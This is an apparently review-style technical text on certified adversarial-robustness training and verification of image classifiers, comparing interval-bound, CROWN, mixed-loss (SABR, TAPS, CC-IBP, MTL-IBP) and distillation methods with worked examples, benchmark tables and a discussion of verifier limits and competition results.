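At small radii, tight bounds with RGS always gave the best result on this network, but smoothing accounted for only part of their lead over IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN without smoothing reached 53.16% certified accuracy, almost eight points more than IBP, and RGS added less than two points.

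RGS did not solve the puzzle at large radii, where it is most pronounced. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RGS scored almost four points below IBP, and starting from IBP weights only let it match IBP. This leaves the explanation of Jovanović and colleagues unsettled. Their measurements show that the jumps and the curvature exist, and the experiment with widened intervals shows that enough jumps ruin training. But nobody has shown that these features account for most of the gap between CROWN and IBP. RGS is a poor test because it ignores jumps, and PGPE is a noisy one because it explores so few directions. Balauca and colleagues leave open whether other causes contribute.

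One possible explanation is regularisation, the pressure that a training method puts on the weights. Mao and colleagues found in their 2023 study of interval bounds that IBP training makes its own bounds almost exact, while methods without IBP barely tighten them. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii create so many unstable neurons that a network needs strong regularisation to be certifiable, and that CROWN does not provide enough. Their results give this little support. The RGS network at 8/255 kept 25.93% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified 25.25%, so it certified nearly every image that withstood the attack. The network was less robust than the IBP one, and its natural accuracy was slightly lower too. Earlier, Zhang and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that linear relaxations put too much pressure on the weights.

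The computation that tight bounds require also limits their use. On CIFAR-10, RGS training of the network with three convolutional layers took about 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or roughly 350 for the full 160 epochs, while IBP needed one hour on the same type of GPU. Balauca and colleagues could not train CNN7 with CROWN. Their best result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 59.34%, on a wider version of their network, while a method mixing in attacks reached 63.24% on CNN7.

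### Interval bounds after careful tuning

Poor tuning could also create a false ranking, since each method has its own settings. Kaulen and colleagues tested this for IBP, CROWN-IBP and two methods that mix attacks into the loss, but not for full CROWN or smoothing. They gave each method 300 training runs per benchmark and used an automatic search to choose the settings. They then compared the best combinations of natural and certified accuracy each method reached, rather than a single best network.

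The search could also choose how much weight CROWN-IBP should keep on its tighter bound at the end of training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best networks ended with this weight close to zero, which amounts to finishing on IBP. At 2/255, higher weights gave better certified accuracy. These results agree with the schedules Zhang and colleagues had chosen by hand.

IBP's ranking depends on the radius in the same way. At 8/255, it gave some of the best networks when high natural accuracy was the priority, and all four methods were fairly close. At 2/255, and on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, the best combinations of natural and certified accuracy all came from methods that mix in attacks, and none came from IBP or CROWN-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common in this field. When they tuned on separate images, every method's results on CIFAR-10 were worse, so the absolute accuracies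 are somewhat optimistic.

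## Why do newer methods mix attacks into the loss?

In the tuning study by Kaulen and colleagues, the methods that did best at small radii keep IBP because its loss is easy to optimise, and they use an attack to compensate for its loose bounds.

The attack's loss is at or below the true worst-case loss, and the verified loss is at or above it. Both can be far off. When the verified loss is much too high, the optimiser narrows the intervals, which lowers natural accuracy. When the attack's loss is too low, training produces a network whose bounds are too loose for a verifier. Newer methods mix the two losses because a value between them may be closer to the true worst case than either. In the two-class example from the first section, the attack's loss was 0.47, the true worst case was 0.60 and the verified loss was 0.91. The average of the attack's loss and the verified loss is 0.69, which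 is about 0.1 too high, while the verified loss alone is about 0.3 too high.

### The loss stops being a bound

A mixed loss is not a sound bound. In the same example, weighting the verified loss by 0.1 and the attack's loss by 0.9 gives 0.52, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.60. Any weight under about 0.28 on the verified loss also puts the mixture below the true value. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove robustness, even on the training images, and any guarantee has to come from the verifier that checks the finished network.

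The mixed loss is never lower than the attack's loss, so it can fall below the worst-case loss only when the attack has missed the worst point. For most images, nobody knows whether this has happened. The training loss is therefore a poor basis for choosing between versions of a network, which is why CTBENCH uses weight averaging for these methods.

### SABR: interval bounds on a small box

SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) runs IBP on a small box inside the ball. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, choose the box with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

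1. Set the radius of the box to τ = λε.
2. Run a PGD attack over the whole ball and keep the point with the highest loss, x_adv.
3. Move x_adv towards the image x, just far enough that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the ball. Call the new point x′.
4. Run IBP on the box of radius τ around x′ to get margin bounds b_i.
5. Use log(1 + Σ exp(−b_i)) as the loss.

Step 3 moves each input value by at most τ, so the box still contains x_adv. If the attack has found the true worst point, the SABR loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the whole ball. Otherwise, it is only guaranteed to bound the loss inside the box. SABR becomes adversarial training at λ = 0, where the box shrinks to the attack point, and IBP training at λ = 1, where the box is the whole ball.

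Müller and colleagues explain the benefit by writing each IBP margin bound as roughly the margin at the centre of the box minus the radius of the margin's interval. Raising the centre margin makes the network more accurate at that point, while reducing the radius makes it less sensitive to its inputs, and these aims usually conflict. A smaller box has a smaller radius term, so training puts more weight on accuracy.

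The radius also shrinks faster than the box does. Müller and colleagues proved this for a ReLU layer whose interval centres lie below zero more often than above it, as they observed in trained networks. The ReLU maps a short interval well below zero to the single value 0, so its width disappears, while a long interval extends past zero and keeps part of its width. In one of their examples, the centres follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, so about 2% of the neurons are active when the box is tiny. The layer then keeps about 2% of the average width, whereas it keeps half the width of a very large box. Most weight layers in their networks widen intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, so how much width each ReLU layer removes matters a great deal.

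*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies SABR outside classification, to variational autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The paper describes SABR as unsound. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, boxes with a tenth of the attack radius lowered the baseline error from 0.0062 to 0.0054 and the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

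TAPS, which Mao, Müller, Fischer and Vechev introduced in 2023, divides the network by depth. IBP bounds the first layers and gives an interval [l, u] for every neuron at the split. An attack then searches that box of hidden values for the smallest margin that the remaining layers can produce. It runs once for each wrong class i and returns a value a_i, and the loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−a_i)).

The IBP box is too large because it contains hidden values that no input produces, while the attack may miss the worst point in the box. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the attack's underestimate as compensating for some of IBP's overestimate. The two errors are not guaranteed to cancel, so the result can be above or below the true worst-case loss. A variant called STAPS starts from a small SABR box instead of the whole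 ball.

Melis and colleagues also compare training times. If an ordinary training step takes time T and the attack has M steps, IBP takes 2T per batch and SABR takes (M + 2)T. SABR therefore takes about 1.5 times as long as IBP with a one-step attack, and five times as long with eight steps. TAPS needs a separate attack for every class, so with ten classes and ten attack steps it does 110 times as much computation as ordinary training in the layers after the split.

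### CC-IBP and MTL-IBP: mixing the results

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* proposes simpler mixtures, which use a weight α between 0 and 1 to combine the results of one attack on the full network and one IBP calculation over the full ball.

CC-IBP, named after the convex combination it takes, mixes the margins before computing the loss. If m_i(x_adv) is the margin at the attack point and b_i the IBP bound, it uses

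c_i = (1 − α) m_i(x_adv) + α b_i
loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−c_i)).

MTL-IBP mixes the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × verified loss.

MTL stands for multi-task learning, because one can view accuracy under attack and provable robustness as two tasks that share a network. A third version, Exp-IBP, mixes the logarithms of the two losses. For the same α and bounds, the CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is convex in the margins.

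CROWN-IBP also averages two margin bounds, but both are sound. CC-IBP replaces one of them with the margin at an attack point. It keeps its weight α constant during training, whereas CROWN-IBP changes its weight as the radius grows.

### The losses on the small network

In the hand-worked network at radius 0.6, PGD reaches the point (0.4, 0), where the margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.513. The IBP margin is −0.4 and the verified loss is 0.913.

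With α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages the two margins to 0, for a loss of log 2 = 0.693, and MTL-IBP averages the two losses to 0.713. SABR with λ = 0.5 uses a box of radius 0.3 and moves its center from the attack point (0.4, 0) to (0.7, 0), so x1 lies between 0.4 and 1.0 and x2 between −0.3 and 0.3. Both hidden neurons then have a lower bound of 0.1, so the margin bound is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2 and the loss is 0.798.

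| α (or λ) | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| 0.25 | 0.598 | 0.613 | 0.593 | 0.644 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.684 | 0.798 |
| 1 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.913 |

SABR's loss depends on which worst point the attack returns. The point (0.4, 0.4) also has a margin of 0.4. If the attack returns that point, SABR centres its box on (0.7, 0.3), so the margin bound is 0 and the loss is 0.693.

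If TAPS uses IBP only for the first weight layer, IBP bounds both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 between −0.2 and 2.2. The attack on the rest of the network then sets both to −0.2, which gives a margin of −0.4, the same as with IBP alone. TAPS doesn't help here because all the harmful looseness arises in the first layer. It can help only when IBP would add more looseness in later layers.

On this network the attack finds the exact worst case, so adversarial training computes the worst-case loss exactly and every mixture overestimates it. But adversarial training gives the x2 weights no gradient, so it does nothing to make the network easier to verify. The mixtures make it easier to verify by shrinking those weights. The SABR bound depends on the lower end of each hidden neuron's range, which is 0.4 times its x1 weight minus 0.3 times the absolute value of its x2 weight. Training with SABR therefore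 raises the x1 weights and shrinks the x2 weights from the first step. CC-IBP and MTL-IBP start shrinking the x2 weights only later, once the attack's gradient has raised the x1 weights enough for the IBP loss to stop being flat.

### Expressive losses

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* names the property these losses share. A family of losses L_α, with α between 0 and 1, is expressive if

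- L_0 is the attack's loss and L_1 is the verified loss;
- L_α lies between those two for every α;
- L_α changes continuously with α and rises as α rises.

SABR, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP all meet these conditions. The paper hypothesizes that a single parameter covering the whole range matters more than the exact formula. It also found that the α whose loss is closest to the true worst case does not necessarily give the best network. This goes against the original motivation for mixing and fits what happens on the small network.

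The best α depends on how hard the verification problem is and how strong the final verifier is. A weaker verifier needs a network with tighter bounds and therefore a larger α. For CC-IBP, De Palma used α = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 0.003 on Tiny ImageNet. Even a small α has an effect because IBP margins can be very negative. With an attack margin of 3 and an IBP margin of −100, α = 0.01 gives a mixed margin of 1.97.

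For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the attack takes eight steps and searches a ball 2.1 times as wide as the one to be verified. A point outside the smaller ball can have a higher loss than every point inside it, so the attack's loss may exceed the worst-case loss in the smaller ball. With such settings, the formal definition describes the loss only loosely.

The best evidence for the hypothesis is that different formulas give nearly the same results after tuning. De Palma ran several methods in the same code, four to six times each. The table also includes IBP-R, an older method that isn't expressive. IBP-R adds a penalty to the attack's loss for every unstable neuron. The penalty is the distance the neuron's interval extends above zero multiplied by the distance it extends below. Each cell gives average natural accuracy, then average certified accuracy.

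| Benchmark | SABR | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | IBP-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.38% / 63.54% | 79.83% / 63.51% | 79.87% / 63.21% | 79.55% / 60.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.34% / 35.16% | 54.13% / 34.89% | 54.22% / 35.06% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.13% / 26.46% | 41.31% / 26.45% | 41.20% / 26.37% | 41.10% / 25.95% |

The certified accuracies of the three expressive losses differ by at most about 0.3 points on each benchmark. IBP-R is more than two points behind at 2/255, but on Tiny ImageNet its results overlap with theirs after accounting for random variation. De Palma did not rerun IBP-R at 8/255, where its published certified accuracy was only 27.55%. These results support the hypothesis, although a single non-expressive method can't show that expressivity itself is the cause.

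Melis and colleagues varied α in their own mixed loss from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet. Natural accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply because the verifier could no longer prove much about the networks.

### Learning from an attack-trained network

Networks trained only against attacks are more accurate than certified ones, both on ordinary images and under attack, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Two papers from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy to certified networks through knowledge distillation, in which a trained network (the teacher) supplies targets for training another (the student). In both papers, the teacher is a CNN7 trained against attacks, its weights stay fixed, and the student has the same architecture.

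De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss. It compares features, the outputs of the last hidden layer. For feature j, let t_j be the teacher's value on the unperturbed image, s_j the student's value at the attack point, and l_j and u_j the student's IBP bounds over the ball. The method computes

low_j = (1 − α) s_j + α l_j
high_j = (1 − α) s_j + α u_j

and trains on

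loss = CC-IBP loss + β Σ max((low_j − t_j)², (high_j − t_j)²).

The sum runs over all w features, and β is 5/w in nearly all experiments. With α = 0, the new term compares the teacher's features with the student's at the attack point. With α = 1, it is a sound upper bound on the largest squared distance from the teacher's features to the student's anywhere in the ball.

In the hand-worked network, both features are 0.4 at the attack point and have IBP bounds of 0 and 2.2. With α = 0.5, low is 0.2 and high is 1.3 for each. If the teacher's features are both 1, the larger squared difference is 0.8² = 0.64 for each feature, which sums to 1.28 over the two. The two low values also give the CC-IBP margin, 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. De Palma proved that when the last layer is linear, the CC-IBP margins are always a fixed function of the low and high values, so pulling these values towards the teacher's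 features affects the margins that CC-IBP trains on.

He compared CC-Dist with plain CC-IBP in six runs each. The table shows averages with 95% confidence intervals. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, and ImageNet is again the 64×64 version.

| Benchmark | Method | Natural | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 ± 0.15% | 70.62 ± 0.17% | 64.43 ± 0.24% |
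| | CC-IBP | 79.83 ± 0.29% | 69.03 ± 0.31% | 63.51 ± 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 ± 0.25% | 36.40 ± 0.35% | 35.05 ± 0.50% |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13 ± 0.32% | 36.06 ± 0.42% | 34.89 ± 0.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 ± 0.21% | 32.30 ± 0.07% | 27.61 ± 0.21% |
| | CC-IBP | 41.31 ± 0.40% | 30.00 ± 0.25% | 26.45 ± 0.24% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 ± 0.94% | 18.35 ± 0.69% | 14.12 ± 0.19% |
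| | CC-IBP | 26.41 ± 0.95% | 16.75 ± 0.52% | 13.56 ± 0.15% |

At the small radii, CC-Dist gained 1.8 to 2.6 points of natural accuracy and 0.6 to 1.2 points of certified accuracy, and the intervals don't overlap. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it gained a point of natural accuracy, but its certified accuracy did not clearly change. Adding similar terms to SABR and MTL-IBP also produced gains at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, but did not clearly improve certified accuracy at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at that radius.

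Comparing each student with its teacher shows what carries over. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images because running a complete verifier on the teachers takes a long time.

| Benchmark | Network | Natural | Under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
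| | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

The last column is a rough guide because the sample is small. The same ImageNet student has a certified accuracy of 13.96% on the full test set.

The teacher has to be robust itself. When the teacher was trained on unperturbed images, the student's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% of CC-IBP without a teacher, while its natural accuracy hardly changed. On Tiny ImageNet, replacing the CNN7 teacher with an 18-layer residual network raised the teacher's natural accuracy from 47.18% to 50.90% but lowered the student's natural and certified accuracy. De Palma suggests that training the larger teacher for longer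 might change this.

Distillation adds little training time on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet it raised total training time, including the teacher's, by almost 70%. The resulting networks also take longer to verify. De Palma estimated about 30 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255, compared with about 20 for the CC-IBP network.

### Distilling class probabilities

AD-CERT (Adversarial Distillation for Certification), the method of Melis and colleagues, keeps the teacher away from the bounds. It replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a comparison between two sets of class probabilities:

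loss = (1 − α) KL(teacher at x, student at x_adv) + α × verified loss.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The attack targets the student, which has to give the same probabilities on the perturbed image as the teacher gives on the clean one.

Melis and colleagues proved that this has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. For each class, the slope of the KL term with respect to the student's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. In the small network, the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.60 at the attack point, so the slope for that class is −0.40 with an ordinary label of 1 and −0.20 with a teacher probability of 0.80.

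With ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so adversarial training has no finite optimum. With the teacher's labels, the best margin between two classes is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities for them. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 9%, the KL term is lowest when the student's margin is log 10, about 2.3. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, since training no longer pushes for ever larger margins.

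AD-CERT does not meet the formal definition of an expressive loss. At α = 0 it does not equal the attack's loss, and its KL term is no longer a bound on anything. With the 0.80 teacher and α = 0.5, the loss on the small network is 0.503, slightly below the true worst-case loss of 0.513, even though the attack found the worst point. The loss value matters little in training because the optimiser follows only the slope. But good results from such a loss would show that training can work without meeting the definition's exact conditions.

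For each benchmark, the table compares AD-CERT with the ReLU-based method that previously had the highest certified accuracy. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | AD-CERT | Best earlier method | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% / 98.53% | TAPS or STAPS | 99.16% / 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% / 93.98% | TAPS or STAPS | 98.56% / 93.95% |
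| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.08% | CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% / 35.84% | CC-Dist | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% / 28.19% | CC-Dist | 43.78% / 27.88% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every row, but the leads are small. On MNIST they are one and three images out of 10,000. On the other benchmarks they are 0.3 to 0.5 points, and CC-Dist's natural accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points higher. Melis and colleagues verified with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image, while De Palma used another branch-and-bound program for up to 600 seconds. At 8/255, SortNet, a network built from specialised layers that limit how fast its output can change, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy, well above all the ReLU networks.

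For a more direct comparison with AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in the CTBENCH library with the same teacher, training schedule and verifier. They also tried RSLAD-CERT, which adds a KL term on the unperturbed image. The AD-CERT results differ slightly from those above, partly because some settings were different.

| Benchmark | Method | Natural | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
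| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 79.87% | 68.27% | 64.36% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 53.95% | 36.50% | 35.19% |
| | CC-Dist | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 41.39% | 30.90% | 27.14% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

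AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 5.4 points higher than that of CC-Dist, the feature distillation method, at 2/255 and 4.1 points higher on Tiny ImageNet. Most of that lead comes from CC-Dist's poor results in this code, which were over four points below the 64.60% and 27.88% that De Palma had reported on the same benchmarks. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher might narrow the difference. The evidence is stronger at 8/255, where they trained each method with three random seeds. AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP 35.05% and CC-Dist 34.68%.

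De Palma had run a similar comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. His CC-Dist, which distills features, certified 64.60% at 2/255 and 35.52% at 8/255, while a version that distilled logits instead certified 63.65% and 35.20%. However, the logit version compared the teacher with the mixed CC-IBP margins, which contain IBP bounds, whereas AD-CERT compares the teacher only with the student's output at the attack point. The two papers therefore tested different kinds of logit distillation, and each reported that its own method did better in its own code.

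## What does the proof after training establish?

The certified accuracies in these comparisons come from a verifier run on the fixed weights after training. They are not calculated from the training loss, however low it is.

A sound verified loss can prove robustness, but only at the training image it was computed on. The loss is log(1 + Σ exp(−b_i)). If it is below log 2, about 0.693, the exponentials sum to less than 1, so every b_i is positive and the network is robust at that image. In the hand-worked network at radius 0.6, CROWN's verified loss of 0.513 therefore proves robustness, while IBP's 0.913 does not. A loss that mixes in attacks can be below log 2 without proving robustness. With α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives the same network a loss of 0.553, although the IBP bound on the margin is −0.4.

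Even a proof from a sound loss no longer applies after the next weight update, and the CTBENCH code changes the batch-normalisation statistics after the final update. The proof also does not apply to a new image. Researchers therefore need a separate certificate for each test image. Each certificate covers one finished network and one region of inputs.

### From cheap bounds to branch and bound

A typical verification run takes each test image through a series of checks, with the cheap ones first:

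1. The network classifies the unperturbed image. If the answer is wrong, the image cannot count as certified.
2. An attack such as PGD searches the ball. If it finds a misclassified point, the specification is false.
3. IBP bounds the margins.
4. CROWN, or α-CROWN with adjusted slopes, computes tighter bounds.
5. Branch and bound splits the problem until it has proved every piece, found a counterexample or reached the time limit.

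Only images with a proof from step 3, 4 or 5 count towards certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe one competition entry, SuperSimple, that runs only an attack, CROWN and α-CROWN, to show how many problems these methods alone can solve. The winner, α,β-CROWN, continues with branch and bound. For smaller networks it can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

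Most published results for certified training come from two other branch-and-bound programs, MN-BaB and OVAL. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For their MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 328 test images withstood the attacks but were not proved robust. If MN-BaB used the full 1,000 seconds on each, those images alone took 91 hours. Because of running times like this, Kaulen and colleagues used fast incomplete bounds while searching for good training settings and saved complete verification for the final assessment.

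The verifier's time limit is part of the result, because with a longer limit the same verifier may certify more images, and never fewer, for the same network.

### Splitting the small network

The hand-worked network shows what branch and bound adds. At radius 0.6, x1 lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and x2 between −0.6 and 0.6, and plain IBP gives a lower bound of −0.4 on the margin. Cutting the range of x2 in half raises the bound to exactly 0 on both halves, which is still not a proof. With four equal parts, IBP succeeds:

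| Range of x2 | Lowest h1 | Lowest h2 | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| −0.3 to 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The four parts cover every input in the ball, so the smallest of the four bounds, 0.1, holds for the whole ball. The true minimum is 0.4.

The number of parts needed grows quickly as the true margin approaches 0. At radius 0.79 the worst margin is 0.02, and IBP needs 80 equal parts. At radius 0.9 the specification is false, because the input (0.1, 0) has a margin of −0.2. Splitting cannot give a proof in that case, but evaluating that one input is enough to disprove the specification.

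Splitting the input works here because there are only two input values. Halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2^3072 boxes. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on the phases of unstable ReLUs. PyRAT, another tool in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

A ReLU split helps only if the bounds make use of the new assumption. Take the case in which h1 is inactive, so x1 + x2 is at most 0 and the margin is h2 − 0.4. IBP still lets h2 fall to 0 and returns −0.4. CROWN uses h2 ≥ x1 − x2, and over the original box this gives −0.6. But x1 + x2 is never positive in this case, so adding it to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true:

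m ≥ (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) − 0.4 = 2x1 − 0.4 ≥ 0.4.

This is the idea behind the β in α,β-CROWN. The verifier multiplies each split assumption by a number that is at least 0, adds the result to the linear bound, and adjusts these multipliers to make the bound as high as possible. In this example, the best multiplier is 1. The β in α,β-CROWN is unrelated to the β that weights the two bounds in CROWN-IBP.

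### Why the verifier must suit the training

A relaxation gives tight bounds only when the network's weights keep that relaxation's errors small. Training with one relaxation produces weights that suit it, but a different relaxation may still give loose bounds on the same network.

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, measured this on two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The first was trained with a semidefinite method in the style of Raghunathan and colleagues, and the second with Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation. They checked both networks with a linear-programming (LP) verifier based on Wong and Kolter's relaxation and with a semidefinite (SDP) verifier that neither training method had used. The last two rows for each radius matter most, since an image counts as certified in the combined row if either verifier proves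 it robust.

| Radius | Verifier | Certified, SDP-trained network | Certified, LP-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | LP | 42% | 82% |
| | SDP | 88% | 88% |
| | Either | 88% | 88% |
| 0.25 | LP | 14% | 78% |
| | SDP | 22% | 22% |
| | Either | 36% | 78% |

Maleki and colleagues report 82% for the LP verifier on the LP-trained network, but one sentence of their paper gives 88%. The 82% is more likely to be right, because they repeat it elsewhere and because their combined method, which runs the SDP verifier only where the LP verifier fails, took 18% of the SDP verifier's time on that network.

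The experiment has weaknesses. Every accuracy is an even whole percentage, which suggests a sample of about 50 images. The SDP verifier's results and running times are also identical for the two networks at every radius, including a time of 328.98 minutes per image at 0.1. Two different networks would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so the SDP rows are less trustworthy than the LP rows. In a similar comparison, Raghunathan and colleagues had certified 1% and 74% with Wong and Kolter's bound. The mismatch has the same direction in both studies, though its size differs.

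At radius 0.25, one verifier certified 14% of the images for the SDP-trained network and the other certified 22%. They had no images in common, since together they certified 36%. Maleki and colleagues attribute this to the SDP solver, which often failed to converge. Combining verifiers is safe because one sound proof is enough to certify an image. For the same reason, a verifier can use the higher of the IBP and CROWN lower bounds on each margin. This helps with IBP-trained networks, where CROWN alone may certify far fewer images.

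Branch and bound reduces the mismatch, because a complete verifier can start from any relaxation. The mismatch returns on networks with many unstable ReLUs and loose initial bounds, where the verifier reaches its time limit before it finishes.

### What certified accuracy leaves open

Certified accuracy is proved for a particular set of images, and for new images it is a statistical estimate. If a verifier certifies a network on 64.41% of 10,000 test images, the sampling uncertainty is about one percentage point either way, provided that the new images come from the same source and nobody tuned the network on the test set. The certificates don't show which new images will fail.

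Different certified networks often fail on the same images, though. Mao and colleagues compared six MNIST networks, each from a different certified training method, at radius 0.1. If the failures were independent, about 9,062 of the 10,000 test images would have been certifiable on all six networks, and almost none would have failed on all six. The actual numbers were 9,743 and 93. Some images seem to be hard for every method, so switching to another certified network makes few of them certifiable.

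**Without a label, a verifier can prove only that the prediction stays the same.** In a test set, researchers know that a picture shows a cat and can ask for a proof that the network answers "cat" over the whole ball. A deployed classifier receives pictures without labels. If it predicts "ship", the verifier can prove that it also classifies every nearby image as "ship", but the proof is just as valid if the picture shows a cat. Requirements on whole regions of aircraft states, such as those for ACAS Xu, avoid this problem because they don't need a label for each input.

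Suppose an attacker changes a clean image x into x′ by at most ε per value. If the verifier proves that the prediction is constant in the ball of radius ε around x′, the attack has not changed the class, because that ball contains x. But a certificate around x does not guarantee one around x′, whose ball can extend up to 2ε from x. In the small network, the input (1, 0) is robust at radius 0.6. An attacker can move it to (0.4, 0), which the network still classifies correctly. The ball of radius 0.6 around that point contains (−0.2, 0), where the margin is −0.4, so the verifier cannot certify the attacked input. Certified accuracy at ε therefore overstates how often a system could certify attacked inputs as they arrive.

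The proof also covers only inputs in the specified set. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side can change some pixels from black to white, far beyond a radius of 0.3. Mao and colleagues measured, but did not certify, the accuracy of their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption that the l-infinity ball does not cover. Certified training usually gave higher accuracy on corrupted images, relative to accuracy on clean ones, than ordinary training did. Both certified and adversarial training failed on changes in brightness. Certified training clearly helped on images reduced to their edges, while adversarial training did better on images with an added stripe. A method's rank in certified accuracy poorly predicted its rank on the corruptions.

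Some images remain undecided. The table shows how many there are for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where Mao and colleagues used PGD and the attack built into MN-BaB.

| Training method | Certified | Withstood the attacks | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 57.28% | 0.17% |
| TAPS | 61.27% | 62.62% | 1.35% |
| STAPS | 64.21% | 66.09% | 1.88% |
| SABR | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95% |
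| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28% |

The IBP network has the lowest certified accuracy, but its true robustness is known almost exactly. The MTL-IBP network has more certified images, but it also has thirty times as many images as the IBP network that are neither proven robust nor shown to be vulnerable.

### When the verifier is wrong

All of this assumes that the verifier's answers are correct. Verifiers are large programs that run on several kinds of hardware, and a mistake in one can cause it to report a false specification as proved.

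The annual neural network verification competition detects some mistakes by comparing tools. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so one false proof cancels the points from fifteen correct answers. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists this requirement among that year's improvements.

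Rounding also caused problems with counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed a counterexample to break the constraints by a small tolerance. The relaxed specification covered slightly more inputs, so it could be false when the original was true, and two tools with opposite answers could both be judged correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance for inputs and recomputed every output in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that meets the output condition only within 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the reference computation also rounds, so results very close to the boundary can still depend on numerical details.

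Their report gives examples of how tools go wrong. Agate, a new verifier, produced invalid counterexamples because of a late bug, which its developer has since fixed. SobolBox tests a network at sampled points and reports a specification as proved if the sampled outputs rule out a violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. Second place went to vibecheck, whose developers created it with the AI coding tool Claude Code over two months.

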